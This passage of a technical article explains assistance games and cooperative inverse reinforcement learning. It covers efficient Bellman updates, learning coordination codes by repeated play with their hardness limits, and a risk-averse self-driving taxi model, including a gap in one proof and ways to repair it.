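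The method helps only as far as the parties share observations. In Witsenhausen's problem they share none, so the coordinator would have to choose both rules without observing anything, and the problem would be as hard as before.

Assistance games are close to the ideal case because the human and robot see the same states and actions, and the only private information is θ. At each step, the coordinator therefore picks an action for the robot and a rule for the human that maps each possible θ to an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the resulting POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| the number of possible parameters. In a general team, the coordinator must also track each member's whole history of private observations, and exact algorithms take doubly exponential time.

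They also show that in some optimal pair of strategies, the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. This avoids the chain of estimates about estimates that arises in other problems with many periods. The human has seen everything the robot has seen, so she can work out its belief, and she does not need to estimate θ. If the robot had private information, the chain would return.

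### Ten million rules, and how to avoid them

The reduction is exact, but it gives the coordinator a very large number of options. Suppose the human has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values. A rule for the human assigns one action to each value of θ, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator must choose among nearly 49 million combinations at every step. Each additional value of θ multiplies that number by five.

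*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this factor. A *Bellman update*, the basic step of dynamic programming, works backwards from the end of the problem, computing the value of acting now from the values of the situations that could follow. In the standard update, the planner must search for the human's rule. The paper's update searches only over plans for the robot. A plan σ consists of an action now, aᴿ, and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action the human might take in response.

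Once the robot's plan is fixed, the human's best action is easy to find. Let b(θ) be the probability of each parameter and Q(θ, a) the value of her taking action a when the parameter is θ and the robot follows its plan. A rule δ for the human is worth

Σ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)),

summed over θ. Her action at one value of θ appears in only one term, so the best rule simply takes the best action in each term separately. With 10 values and 5 actions, that means computing 50 numbers instead of comparing 9,765,625 rules. The modified update puts this maximum inside the usual formula:

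α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α_v(aᴴ)(s′).

In this formula, s includes θ, the maximum is over aᴴ, the sum is over next states s′, T is the probability of reaching each one, and γ is the discount factor. The term α_v(aᴴ) is the value of the plan the robot will follow after seeing aᴴ. Malik and colleagues prove that the update still finds an optimal policy and that it reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, where |Aᴴ| is the number of human actions.

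The paperclip game shows why the planner loses nothing by not listing the human's possible thresholds. A plan for the robot assigns one of three replies to each of the three things the human might make, so there are 3³ = 27 plans. Under the plan in the table, a human with parameter θ chooses what to make by finding the largest of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. That comparison determines her thresholds.

Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking task. At every step the human and the robot each add one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and both score 1 if they complete the recipe the human has in mind. These are the times, in seconds, to find the optimal robot policy with two ingredients.

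| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 |

Extra ingredients slowed both methods far more than extra recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. For larger kitchens, the researchers used the same idea in approximate algorithms, one of which handled a problem with about 10 billion states. But with four recipes and four ingredients, that algorithm averaged only 0.63 out of 1 within its limit of 30,000 simulated runs, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified version.

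### What the method assumes about the human

The shortcut requires the human to know θ and see the full state. She must also take the robot's future actions into account when choosing her own, because Q depends on the robot's plan. The original model further requires her to choose the best action every time. Malik and colleagues relax this last requirement, since their update works with any known formula that converts Q values into action probabilities. In one such formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. She can therefore make mistakes, but the robot must know how likely each one is, and she must still take its plan into account.

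In the cooking task, a human who looks ahead will sometimes waste a turn to show the robot what she wants. A sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes, which only soup requires. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, and a robot that knows she would have added tomatoes for soup can infer that she wants a sandwich. When the human instead cooked as if alone, and the robot interpreted her actions on that assumption, the pair failed up to half the time.

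Malik and colleagues also paired robots with simulated humans who did not behave as the robots assumed. With three ingredients and four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time if the human taught, even when she made random errors. If she cooked as if alone, success fell to about 70 per cent, and to about 40 per cent if she also made errors. The robot's performance depended more on whether the human taught than on whether she was accurate. The only evidence they offer on whether real people teach this way is what they call a very preliminary pilot study.

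The robot's prior also has to include the truth. Russell describes a robot that is certain a clip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to its user, when it is worth 12. The robot offers her four clips for one staple. She refuses, because the clips are worth 48 cents to her and the staple 88. Even at the robot's lowest value for a clip, 25 cents, she would be turning down a dollar's worth of clips to keep a 75-cent staple, so the robot can only explain the refusal as a mistake. The mistake is smallest if a clip is worth 25 cents, so repeated refusals make the robot increasingly certain of that figure. It then has a fixed, wrong objective and no reason to ask her anything more.

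Russell's remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference, but that is hard to do with a parameter θ chosen in advance. If a user values clips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, no single value of θ describes her preferences.

The calculations also assume that both parties care only about expected reward, which is why the robot in the paperclip game needed only the mean of its belief. The mean is no longer enough if the user is risk-averse, like Capponi and colleagues' taxi passenger.

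### Two codes for the same game

The coordinator's solution gives each party a strategy that it has to follow. The paperclip game has a second equilibrium, although Russell writes that it has only one. As with the carriers' nudge, the code can be reversed, so that the human makes two staples when she values clips highly and the robot responds to staples by making 90 clips. Her total after two staples is 2(1 − θ) + 90θ, which is more than $51 when θ is above 49/88, or about 0.557. The robot's replies are again the best available given what her choices reveal.

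The reversed code is slightly worse, at $68.28 on average instead of $69.27, because the human makes the items she values less. The two parties could lose much more by using different codes. With θ = 0.9, the usual code yields $82.80 and the reversed one $81.20. If the human uses the usual code and the robot the reversed one, she makes two clips, the robot makes 90 staples, and the total is $10.80.

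Few people would choose the reversed code in this game, because making what they want is an obvious way to ask for more of it. But an action often has no natural meaning. For example, a human who does nothing in the kitchen could be asking for a sandwich, thinking, or waiting for the kettle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both parties with one set of policies is infeasible, though they suggest the solutions could help train people as teachers.

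### Learning a code by repeated play

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask how well two parties can do when they must learn their code as they play. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and replies. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot of 2016, this assistant sees the reward, though not what other replies would have earned. The sequence of preferences can be anything, as long as it does not depend on how the two have played.

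Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success against the best fixed code in hindsight. A code is a pair of rules, one from preferences to human actions and one from human actions to replies, and the best code is the one with the highest total reward over all T rounds. The *assistance regret* is a chosen share α of that total, minus what the human and the assistant actually earned. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, they give efficient algorithms for both parties whose regret grows like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the parties can agree beforehand on a dictionary that translates strings of human actions into policies for the assistant, the regret grows only like T^(1/2). Ignoring constants, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 without the dictionary and 0.01 with it.

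The human does most of the planning. She runs an algorithm that chooses a code for both parties, and she plays her own half of it. The assistant has no access to her plan. For each human action, it separately tracks which replies have earned the most reward, giving more weight to recent rounds so that it can follow changes. This works if the human changes her code rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. Her algorithm changes the code about √T times in T rounds. An assistant that has to relearn its replies p times over those rounds loses about √(Tp) in reward, which is T^(3/4) when p = √T. The dictionary removes most of this loss, because after each change she can communicate the new policy through a short sequence of actions, and the assistant doesn't have to rediscover it by trial and error.

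These guarantees apply to a pair of algorithms, one for the human and one for the assistant. The human has the demanding task of knowing the whole reward function and optimising over joint codes between rounds. The assistant's algorithm is much more practical, since it needs only a list of its own actions and the reward after each round. It is an open question whether any pair of algorithms can reach the T^(1/2) rate without a dictionary.

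### Why 63 per cent

The limit of 1 − 1/e arises because choosing a good code is hard, even for someone who controls both parties. Suppose a user has two buttons for ordering lunch. Each day she wants one of six dishes, all equally likely, and the assistant can send one of three trays. Tray A holds dishes 1 to 3, tray B holds 4 to 6 and tray C holds 2 to 5. The reward is 1 if the tray contains the dish she wants. Each button can call only one tray, so the best code assigns A and B to the buttons and always succeeds.

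A quick method is to choose the fullest tray first and then the one that adds most to it. That picks C and then either of the others, which covers five dishes out of six. In general, if some k trays cover everything, then at each step at least one of them covers at least 1/k of the dishes still missing. Choosing the best tray each time therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the dishes uncovered after k choices. This limit is a quarter for two trays and rises towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that also works round by round and has the same guarantee of covering at least 63 per cent.

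Checking every pair is easy with three trays, but 60 trays and 30 buttons give more than 10¹⁷ combinations. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage in such problems is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any covering problem can be rewritten as an assistance game in which the human's action serves only as a signal. So unless RP = NP, no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee a larger share of the best joint code in every assistance game. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP.

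This is a worst-case result. The paperclip game has an exact solution that fits in a small table, and many practical games may be easy too. But a designer cannot expect a general-purpose method to find the best code for every user and task, however well the parties' interests agree.

### The price of choosing separately

That limit would apply even to one program that controlled both parties. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove a result where the loss comes entirely from having two decision makers. Suppose the user now has two buttons and wants one of three dishes, and the assistant sends a single dish. An adversary picks the dish she wants each round after seeing their past play. In hindsight, a code that leaves out the rarest dish would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, but the adversary can keep the pair from being right more than half the time.

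This is because the human and the assistant make their random choices independently. For a dish to arrive more than half the time, the assistant must respond to some button with that dish more than half the time. Two buttons can do this for at most two dishes, so the adversary can always pick a third. A single controller could choose at random in each round which dish to leave out and set both rules to match, and would then be right two-thirds of the time whatever the adversary did. The human and the assistant could do the same if they shared a secret list of random numbers. Without a way to randomise together, their success rate falls from two-thirds to a half, even though they want exactly the same thing.

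A common objective removes conflict from an assistance game, but it does not make the two parties one decision maker. They must also have the same prior and settle on the same code before the human learns θ, in which case the coordinator's optimisation describes them exactly.

One practical way to settle the code is for the machine to commit first. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), a learner announces its policy at the start of each episode, and the human, who knows the reward, then responds. In one example, the learner unlocks doors in a maze and the human walks to a target that the learner cannot see. By opening different doors in different episodes, the learner can find out more about where she is heading than by watching her in the same maze each time. In random problems and specially built mazes, this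 approach estimated the reward much better than standard inverse reinforcement learning.

A robot in the paperclip game could likewise publish its three replies before the human makes anything. A human with θ = 0.9 would then make clips if the robot published the usual code, or staples if it published the reversed one. She would avoid the $10.80 outcome in both cases, provided she read the announcement and the robot kept to it.

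## A self-driving taxi that does not know its passenger's risk aversion

Both parties in the paperclip game cared only about expected reward, but many taxi passengers care about more than the expected journey time. Someone with a train to catch may accept a slower road if its traffic is more predictable, and someone going home for the evening may not. A self-driving taxi can look up the traffic on both roads but has no data on how much a new passenger minds uncertainty.

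Capponi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two routes. Route A takes 30 minutes on average, with a variance of 400, so a typical deviation is 20 minutes. Route B takes 35 minutes on average, with a variance of 100, so a typical deviation is 10 minutes. The passenger scores each route by its expected time plus θ times its variance. Suppose a relaxed passenger has θ = 0.01 and a cautious one θ = 0.05.

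| Route | Expected time | Variance | Relaxed passenger's score | Cautious passenger's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 400 | 34 | 50 |
| B | 35 | 100 | 36 | 40 |

A journey of known length has no variance, so its score is its length. Route A's score of 50 for the cautious passenger therefore means she dislikes it as much as a journey of exactly 50 minutes. The routes score the same when θ is 1/60, or about 0.017. Passengers with a lower θ prefer A, and those with a higher θ prefer B.

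### Uncertain traffic and uncertain passengers

Capponi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk. *Context-driven risk* is uncertainty in the task itself, here the traffic, and the passenger evaluates it with her own θ. *Human-driven risk* is the machine's uncertainty about which type of person it serves, and the machine evaluates it by a rule that its designer chooses. The designer might want the taxi to do well for the average passenger, or to protect the passengers it serves worst.

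In the taxi, human-driven risk depends on context-driven risk. If both journey times were certain, θ would have no effect and every passenger would want the faster road.

The full model covers T periods, and Capponi and colleagues define it by the tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴹ}, Θ, {ρᴴ, ρᴹ}, P, c, π₁⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Position and traffic |
| Aᴴ, Aᴹ | Actions of the human and the machine | Accept or override; choose a route |
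| Θ | Possible types, which only the human observes | 0.01 and 0.05 |
| ρᴴ | The human's risk measure, which depends on θ | Expected time plus θ times variance |
| ρᴹ | The machine's risk measure over types | The average, or the worst case |
| P | Probabilities of the next state, given the current state and both actions | How the traffic changes |
| c | The cost that both incur in each period | Minutes, plus any cost of overriding |
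| π₁ | The prior over types, which both know | The share of passengers who are cautious |

Let C be the total cost over all periods. A human of type θ minimises

V(θ) = ρᴴ_θ(C),

which depends on her strategy σᴴ and the machine's strategy σᴹ. The machine does not know θ, so from its side V(θ) is itself an uncertain number. It minimises ρᴹ(V(θ)), with θ distributed according to its belief. One risk measure therefore sits inside another. The inner one turns uncertain traffic into a score for each type of passenger, and the outer one turns the scores of all the types into a single number for the taxi.

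After seeing the human take action a, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

πₜ₊₁(θ) = πₜ(θ) σᴴ(a; θ) / Σ πₜ(θ′) σᴴ(a; θ′).

Here σᴴ(a; θ) is the probability that a human of type θ takes action a in the current situation, and the sum runs over all types θ′. The traffic does not appear in the formula because any given change in traffic is equally likely for every type of passenger.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, marked with asterisks, that satisfies two inequalities:

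- for every type θ and every alternative σᴴ, V(θ; σᴴ\*, σᴹ\*) ≤ V(θ; σᴴ, σᴹ\*);
- for every alternative σᴹ, ρᴹ(V(θ; σᴴ\*, σᴹ\*)) ≤ ρᴹ(V(θ; σᴴ\*, σᴹ)).

This is a Nash equilibrium in which each type of passenger counts as a separate player. The machine's beliefs must also follow from σᴴ\* by Bayes' rule. Both inequalities compare whole strategies as the parties evaluate them at the start of the journey, which will matter once it is under way.

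Once the machine learns the passenger's type, V(θ) is a known number. Any risk measure that is translation invariant and assigns zero to a cost of zero leaves a known number unchanged, so the machine's objective is V(θ), the same as the passenger's. Capponi and colleagues therefore call this case cooperative. The traffic may be as uncertain as before, but only the passenger's risk aversion now affects how that uncertainty is weighed.

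Capponi and colleagues also relate their model to the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which is the case where both parties are risk neutral, so both risk measures are expectations. The hidden type θ must then describe something other than risk aversion, such as a preference for the coast road, because a θ that only multiplies the variance has no effect on an expectation.

### Choosing a default route

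Suppose the taxi proposes a default route and the passenger can accept or override it. Overriding takes time and attention, which she counts as 4 minutes.

If the default is A, the relaxed passenger accepts it and scores 34. The cautious passenger would score 50 by accepting, so she overrides it and scores 40 + 4 = 44. If the default is B, the cautious passenger accepts it and scores 40. The relaxed passenger would prefer A, but switching would bring her score to 34 + 4 = 38, so she accepts B and scores 36.

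| Default | Relaxed | Cautious | Average if 90% are relaxed | Average if 50% are relaxed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 44 | 35.0 | 39 | 44 |
| B | 36 | 40 | 36.4 | 38 | 40 |

When nine passengers in ten are relaxed, a taxi that minimises the average score defaults to A, while a taxi that minimises the worst case defaults to B. The roads, the passengers and the belief are the same for both taxis, which differ only in how they evaluate human-driven risk.

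A designer might also choose a goal between these extremes, such as the best average for the worst-served quarter of passengers. With default A, that quarter contains all the cautious passengers and some relaxed ones, and its average is 38. With default B the average is 37.6, so the taxi should choose B. The choice switches to A once the average covers more than the worst-served 30 per cent. A taxi that averages over everyone should choose A whenever more than two-thirds of passengers are relaxed.

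The worst-case taxi treats everyone as cautious, because on any given route a higher θ always means a higher score. Majumdar and Pavone describe how worst-case reasoning about accidents could keep a car in the garage forever if its only goal were never to crash.

### What the taxi learns from an override

With default A, relaxed passengers accept and cautious passengers override, so one ride reveals the passenger's type, except that in practice people sometimes press buttons by accident. If 10 per cent of passengers are cautious and 5 per cent of relaxed ones override by mistake, an override raises the probability that the passenger is cautious from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 0.69. With default B, both types accept, so the taxi learns nothing about the passenger's type.

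A taxi that expects to carry the same passenger again may therefore choose a default partly for what it will reveal about her. Suppose the two types are equally likely, the passenger will take five rides, and traffic on different days is independent, so her scores add up. Default B on every ride gives an average total of 190. If the taxi starts with A and then uses whichever route suits her, the relaxed passenger scores 5 × 34 = 170 and the cautious one 44 + 4 × 40 = 204, for an average of 187. The first ride is worse than with B, averaging 39 instead of 38, but each later ride averages 37.

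The relaxed passenger can also gain by overriding on the first day if the taxi starts with B but switches to A for good after an override. Her total over five rides is then 38 + 4 × 34 = 174, compared with 180 if she accepts B every time. On a single ride, overriding would not be worthwhile, since it saves her 2 minutes but carries a penalty of 4. Over five rides, it lowers her total because the taxi uses it as evidence about her risk aversion, much as the person in the soup-and-sandwich kitchen could gain by wasting a turn.

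The average is 187 with either starting default, since half the passengers have to override once and the default only determines which half. A taxi that minimises the average should therefore start with the route that suits the more common type. One that minimises the worst case should start with B, which leaves the cautious passenger with a total of 200 instead of 204.

### Choosing at the same moment

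So far the passenger has seen the taxi's default before deciding whether to override it. Suppose instead that she must either name a route when she books or leave the choice to the taxi, and that the taxi sets its default at the same moment. Naming a route adds 4 to the score. The two types of passenger are equally likely, there is one ride, and the taxi minimises the average score.

In one equilibrium, the taxi defaults to B and neither type of passenger names a route, so the average score is 38. If the taxi switched its default to A, a cautious passenger who stayed silent would take the road she scores at 50, and the average would rise to 42. Naming A would raise the relaxed passenger's score from 36 to 38, and the cautious passenger already gets her preferred road without naming it.

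In another equilibrium, the default is A, the relaxed passenger says nothing, and the cautious one names B. The average score is 39. The cautious passenger would do worse by staying silent to save the 4 minutes, because she would get route A, with a score of 50. The taxi wouldn't gain by switching its default to B either. The cautious passenger has already spent the 4 minutes naming her route, so the switch would affect only relaxed passengers, raising their score from 34 to 36 and the average to 40.

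Like the carriers who both go right, the taxi and passenger can do better only if both change. This problem goes away if the taxi displays its default first. Both types of passenger accept B, which gives an average cost of 38. If the taxi displays A, the cautious passenger overrides it and the average is 39, so the taxi displays B.

This reasoning assumes that the passenger responds sensibly to whatever the screen shows, but the two inequalities do not require that. Suppose the cautious passenger's strategy is to insist on B and pay the 4 whatever the screen shows, even if it already shows B. The taxi's best reply is then A, and her strategy is optimal against A, so the inequalities hold and the worse equilibrium remains. *Subgame perfection* rules it out by requiring each party's strategy to remain optimal from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Her strategy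 fails this requirement because, if the screen showed B, she would pay to insist on a route the taxi had already chosen. Capponi and colleagues caution that their equilibria need not be subgame perfect.

### From a game to one planner

Pairs of strategies that satisfy two inequalities are hard to find, so Capponi and colleagues use the coordinator method of Nayyar and colleagues. The coordinator chooses the taxi's strategy and a rule for each type of passenger to minimise the taxi's objective, ρᴹ(V(θ)). By their Theorem 1, a solution to this single optimisation is an equilibrium of the game.

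The proof covers each requirement in turn.

1. The machine cannot improve on the solution by changing its strategy alone, because the coordinator minimised the machine's own objective over all strategies.
2. The beliefs are consistent, because the coordinator updates them by Bayes' rule using the rules it assigned.
3. Suppose some type of passenger could lower her score by changing her rule. The coordinator could then have assigned her the better rule. Her score would be lower and those of the other types would be the same, so by monotonicity the coordinator's objective would be lower too. That contradicts the assumption that the coordinator had already found the minimum.

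The third step has a gap, because monotonicity, as Capponi and colleagues define it, guarantees only that the objective does not rise when one type's score falls. If the objective stays the same, there is no contradiction.

The two routes are enough to show this. If the taxi minimises the worst case across the two types of passenger, default B is the better choice. The worst case is at least 44 under default A, because of the cautious passenger, and 40 under default B if both types accept. It is also 40 if the relaxed passenger overrides default B, since she then scores 38 and the cautious passenger still scores 40. This second plan therefore also solves the coordinator's problem, but it is not an equilibrium, because the relaxed passenger could lower her score to 36 by accepting the default.

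A taxi programmed with such a plan could do harm on later rides. It would treat every acceptance of B as proof that the passenger is cautious, so it would misclassify relaxed passengers, who have a good reason to accept.

Ruiz Lacedelli's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Essays in information relaxations and scenario analysis for partially observable settings*, restates the model for investment advice and credits Capponi and Stern as contributors. The thesis requires only that the risk measures be monotone and repeats the same proof, so the counterexample applies there too.

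The same kind of gap appeared in research on risk-averse planning by a single decision maker. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) gives an example with four equally likely scenarios. In the last stage the planner chooses a number x between 1 and 2, which costs x in two of the scenarios and 4x in the other two. The worst-case cost is therefore at least 4. A plan that sets x = 1 in the two high-cost scenarios and x = 2 in the two low-cost ones still has a worst case of 4, so it counts as optimal, although it costs 1 more than necessary whenever a low-cost scenario occurs. Choosing x = 2 there corresponds to the relaxed passenger's pointless override.

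Their remedy is to require *strict monotonicity*, which means that if one cost is never lower than another and is sometimes higher, its score must be higher. The expected value satisfies this condition as long as every type has a positive probability. The worst case does not, and neither does conditional value at risk when it averages over less than the whole distribution. Shapiro and Ugurlu also give a general test for measures that can be written as the highest expected cost over some set of probability weightings. Such a measure is strictly monotone exactly when every weighting that attains the highest value gives every outcome a positive weight. A taxi that minimises the worst-case cost fails this test because it gives the relaxed passenger zero weight.

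The simpler of two ways to repair Theorem 1 is to require the machine's risk measure to be strictly monotone. A designer who likes the worst-case rule can come very close to it by minimising 99 per cent of the worst case plus 1 per cent of the average. With default B, the plan in which both types accept then scores 39.98 and the plan with the pointless override scores 39.99, so the coordinator picks the first plan, which is an equilibrium.

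The other repair keeps ordinary monotonicity but makes the weaker claim that *some* solution of the coordinator's problem is an equilibrium. Suppose we start from any solution, hold the taxi's strategy fixed as a list of responses to everything it might observe, and replace each type's rule with her best reply to that strategy. No type's score rises, so by monotonicity the taxi's objective doesn't rise either. It was already at its minimum, so the new plan is also a solution. No passenger can improve on this plan, because each is already making her best reply, and neither can the taxi, because the plan attains the minimum over all plans. Applied to the counterexample, this procedure replaces the relaxed passenger's override with acceptance.

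Either repair leaves most of the result intact. A designer can still find an equilibrium by solving one optimisation problem, even though the taxi and its passenger have different information and different attitudes to risk. This requires the machine's risk measure to be monotone but puts no condition on the passenger's, because the coordinator takes each V(θ) as given.

### A taxi that penalises unequal outcomes

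Monotonicity itself is essential. Suppose that the taxi evaluates human-driven risk by the average score of its passengers plus 0.5 times the variance between types, perhaps because its designer wants to treat everyone alike. With two equally likely types, scores of 10 and 10 give an objective of 10. Scores of 10 and 0 have an average of 5 and a variance of 25, which gives 5 + 12.5 = 17.5. A taxi that minimises this objective would choose 10 and 10 over 10 and 0, even though the second option lowers one passenger's score and leaves the other's unchanged.

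On the two routes, this rule puts the taxi and passenger in conflict. With default B and both types accepting, the scores are 36 and 40, and the taxi's objective is 38 + 0.5 × 4 = 40. If the relaxed passenger overrides for no good reason, the scores are 38 and 40, and the objective is 39 + 0.5 × 1 = 39.5. The coordinator would therefore assign her the override. She would do better to ignore the instruction, because doing so lowers her score by 2, but it also raises the taxi's objective by 0.5.

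The worst-case taxi's objective did not depend on what the relaxed passenger did, so a designer could break the tie in her favour without making that objective worse. Here the wasteful plan is strictly better by the taxi's objective, and none of the coordinator's solutions is an equilibrium. The objective favours equality between passengers, which the relaxed passenger has no reason to want. Mean plus variance isn't monotone, so Theorem 1 does not cover this taxi.

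### A passenger who would change her mind on the way

In their main example, Capponi and colleagues also let the passenger use mean plus variance, which is not monotone, although their definition of a risk measure requires monotonicity. This does not affect Theorem 1, which needs only the machine's measure to be monotone, but it can make the passenger prefer a ride whose cost is never lower than the alternative's and sometimes higher.

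Suppose that route A takes either 10 or 50 minutes with equal probability, depending on whether a bridge is open, which gives the mean of 30 and the variance of 400. Route B is closed today. The cautious passenger scores A at 50. Under another plan, if the bridge is open, the taxi circles the block for 20 minutes before dropping her off. The journey then takes 30 or 50 minutes, with a mean of 40 and a variance of 100. This plan scores 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 45, so it is better by her own measure, even though the circling is pointless.

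A plan is *time-consistent* if the person who made it still wants to carry it out later, whatever has happened in the meantime. This plan is not time-consistent, because she would abandon it as soon as the taxi crossed the open bridge. At that point nothing is uncertain, and arriving after 10 minutes is better than arriving after 30.

*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) attributes the inconsistency to the variance term. An expected cost today is the average of the expected costs she will compute at the bridge, so a plan with the lowest expected cost at the bridge in every case also has the lowest expected cost today. Variance lacks this property. At the bridge, the remaining journey has zero variance whether the bridge is open or closed, but at the start the variance is 400 because it includes the difference in cost between the two cases. Circling the block reduces that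 difference.

Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot's decision should never depend on scenarios that it knows can no longer occur. The plan to circle breaks this rule because the taxi would circle only to bring the short journey closer to a long one that the open bridge has already ruled out.

This adds to the caveat about subgame perfection. The inequalities compare strategies at the start, so an equilibrium can include the circling even if the passenger would no longer want it when the taxi carried it out. If the taxi expects her to override the plan once they are past the bridge, the plan isn't credible.

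Conditional value at risk partly solves the problem. If she applies it to the worst half of cases, route A scores 50 with or without the circling. She no longer prefers to waste time after a quick crossing, but at the start she is indifferent to whether she would, which is the tie that Shapiro and Ugurlu describe. *Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018) makes the corresponding point about algorithms. It shows that any plan satisfying the dynamic programming equations is optimal and time-consistent, but that without strict monotonicity an optimal plan may fail to satisfy them.

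Majumdar and Pavone recommend building the score step by step. The passenger would first score the journey beyond the bridge for each case, then apply a risk measure to those scores. Plans made this way are time-consistent if each one-step measure is well behaved, but the resulting number is harder to interpret than the risk of the whole journey. Ruiz Lacedelli has the investor score each period separately by mean and variance, then add up the scores. This avoids the problem but ignores how a gain in one period might offset a loss in another.

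Scoring the whole journey by mean and variance also makes the coordinator's problem hard to solve. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that finding the plan with the highest expected reward under a limit on variance is NP-hard in some cases, even for a single decision maker with no one else's type to infer. Theorem 1 replaces a game with an optimisation problem, but that problem may still be intractable.

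### Simulated passengers and real attitudes to risk

Capponi and colleagues compare policies by *regret*, the extra cost that arises because the machine doesn't know the human's type. In the route example, default A gives the relaxed passenger a regret of 0 and the cautious one a regret of 4, since her cost is 44 instead of 40. Default B gives the relaxed passenger a regret of 2 and the cautious one a regret of 0.

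Minimising the highest regret corrects a bias in the worst-case rule. Cautious passengers score every uncertain route higher than relaxed passengers do, so a taxi that minimises the highest score always chooses the default that is best for cautious passengers, however little they gain from it. Suppose route B took 42 minutes on average instead of 35. The cautious passenger would score B at 47. If the default were A, she would accept it at 50, because overriding it would raise her score to 51. The relaxed passenger would override B and score 38. A taxi that minimises the highest score would still choose B, because the highest score is 47 with B and 50 with A. But default A causes a regret of at most 3, while default B causes the relaxed passenger a regret of 4, so a taxi that minimises the highest regret would choose A.

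Capponi and colleagues simulate three types of passenger and compare the regret of three policies for each type. They show the results only in graphs. Because the passengers are simulated, the comparison illustrates how the model behaves when its assumptions hold. It gives no evidence that real passengers fall into a few types, or that they override a taxi when the model predicts they will.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) reports an experiment in which ten people played a driving game in a commercial simulator. Their behaviour reflected a wide range of attitudes to risk. A learning method that allowed for those attitudes predicted their actions more accurately than one that assumed they minimised expected cost, especially when the participant's car was in significant danger. Ten people are too few to show how risk aversion varies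 across the population, but the result supports the idea that a machine can infer it from behaviour.

A single θ may still fail to describe the passenger. According to *cumulative prospect theory*, a psychological model of choice under risk, people give rare events more weight than their probability warrants and mind losses more than they value equal gains. Suppose route C takes 30 minutes on 98 days in 100 and 130 minutes on the other two, for a mean of 32 and a variance of 196. A passenger who treats the 2 per cent chance as if it were 6 per cent scores C at 36. A taxi that models this score as the mean plus θ times the variance infers a θ of about 0.02 and predicts that she prefers B to A, at 37.0 against 38.2. But if she judges even chances correctly and simply averages the times, she scores A at 30 and B at 35, and prefers A. The taxi's prediction is then wrong even though its data are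 accurate, because no single θ fits both her score for C and her preference for A.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied this kind of mismatch for robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. In preliminary experiments with preferences from risk-sensitive users, a learner based on prospect theory had substantially lower regret than one that assumed expected utility. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, applied prospect theory to a partner whose sensitivity to risk is unknown. In their simulations, a machine that inferred its partner's sensitivity coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner. Both papers address the passenger's (inner) risk measure, but the designer must still choose the outer one.

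### Why not ask the passenger?

If the hidden θ is the only obstacle to cooperation, the taxi could ask the passenger for it. Suppose that answering adds nothing to her score, and that the taxi then takes the route with the lowest score for the θ she states. Neither type of passenger has a reason to lie, because lying would raise her score. The relaxed passenger gets route A and a score of 34 if she tells the truth, and route B and 36 if she claims to be cautious. The cautious passenger gets route B and 40 if she tells the truth, and route A and 50 if she claims to be relaxed.

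This holds for any number of routes and types. A taxi that believes the passenger's statement of θ chooses the route that minimises ρᴴ_θ, so telling the truth gives her the lowest score any route can offer, and a lie can at best match it. The argument requires the taxi to have no other aim once it knows θ, which may not be true of an investment adviser with its own risk tolerance.

A truthful answer lowers the average only from 38 to 37 when the two types are equally likely, and from 35.0 to 34.6 when 90 per cent of passengers are relaxed. It does not help a taxi that minimises the worst case, because the cautious passenger scores 40 with or without it.

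Ruiz Lacedelli nevertheless excludes direct statements from the model because people answer questions about risk inconsistently, and cites research showing that they tend to overstate their tolerance for it. Columbia Engineering's *The Robot That Knows You Better Than You Do*, a magazine article about Capponi's work on automated investment advice, similarly explains that people cannot put a number on their appetite for risk, so the machine has to learn it.

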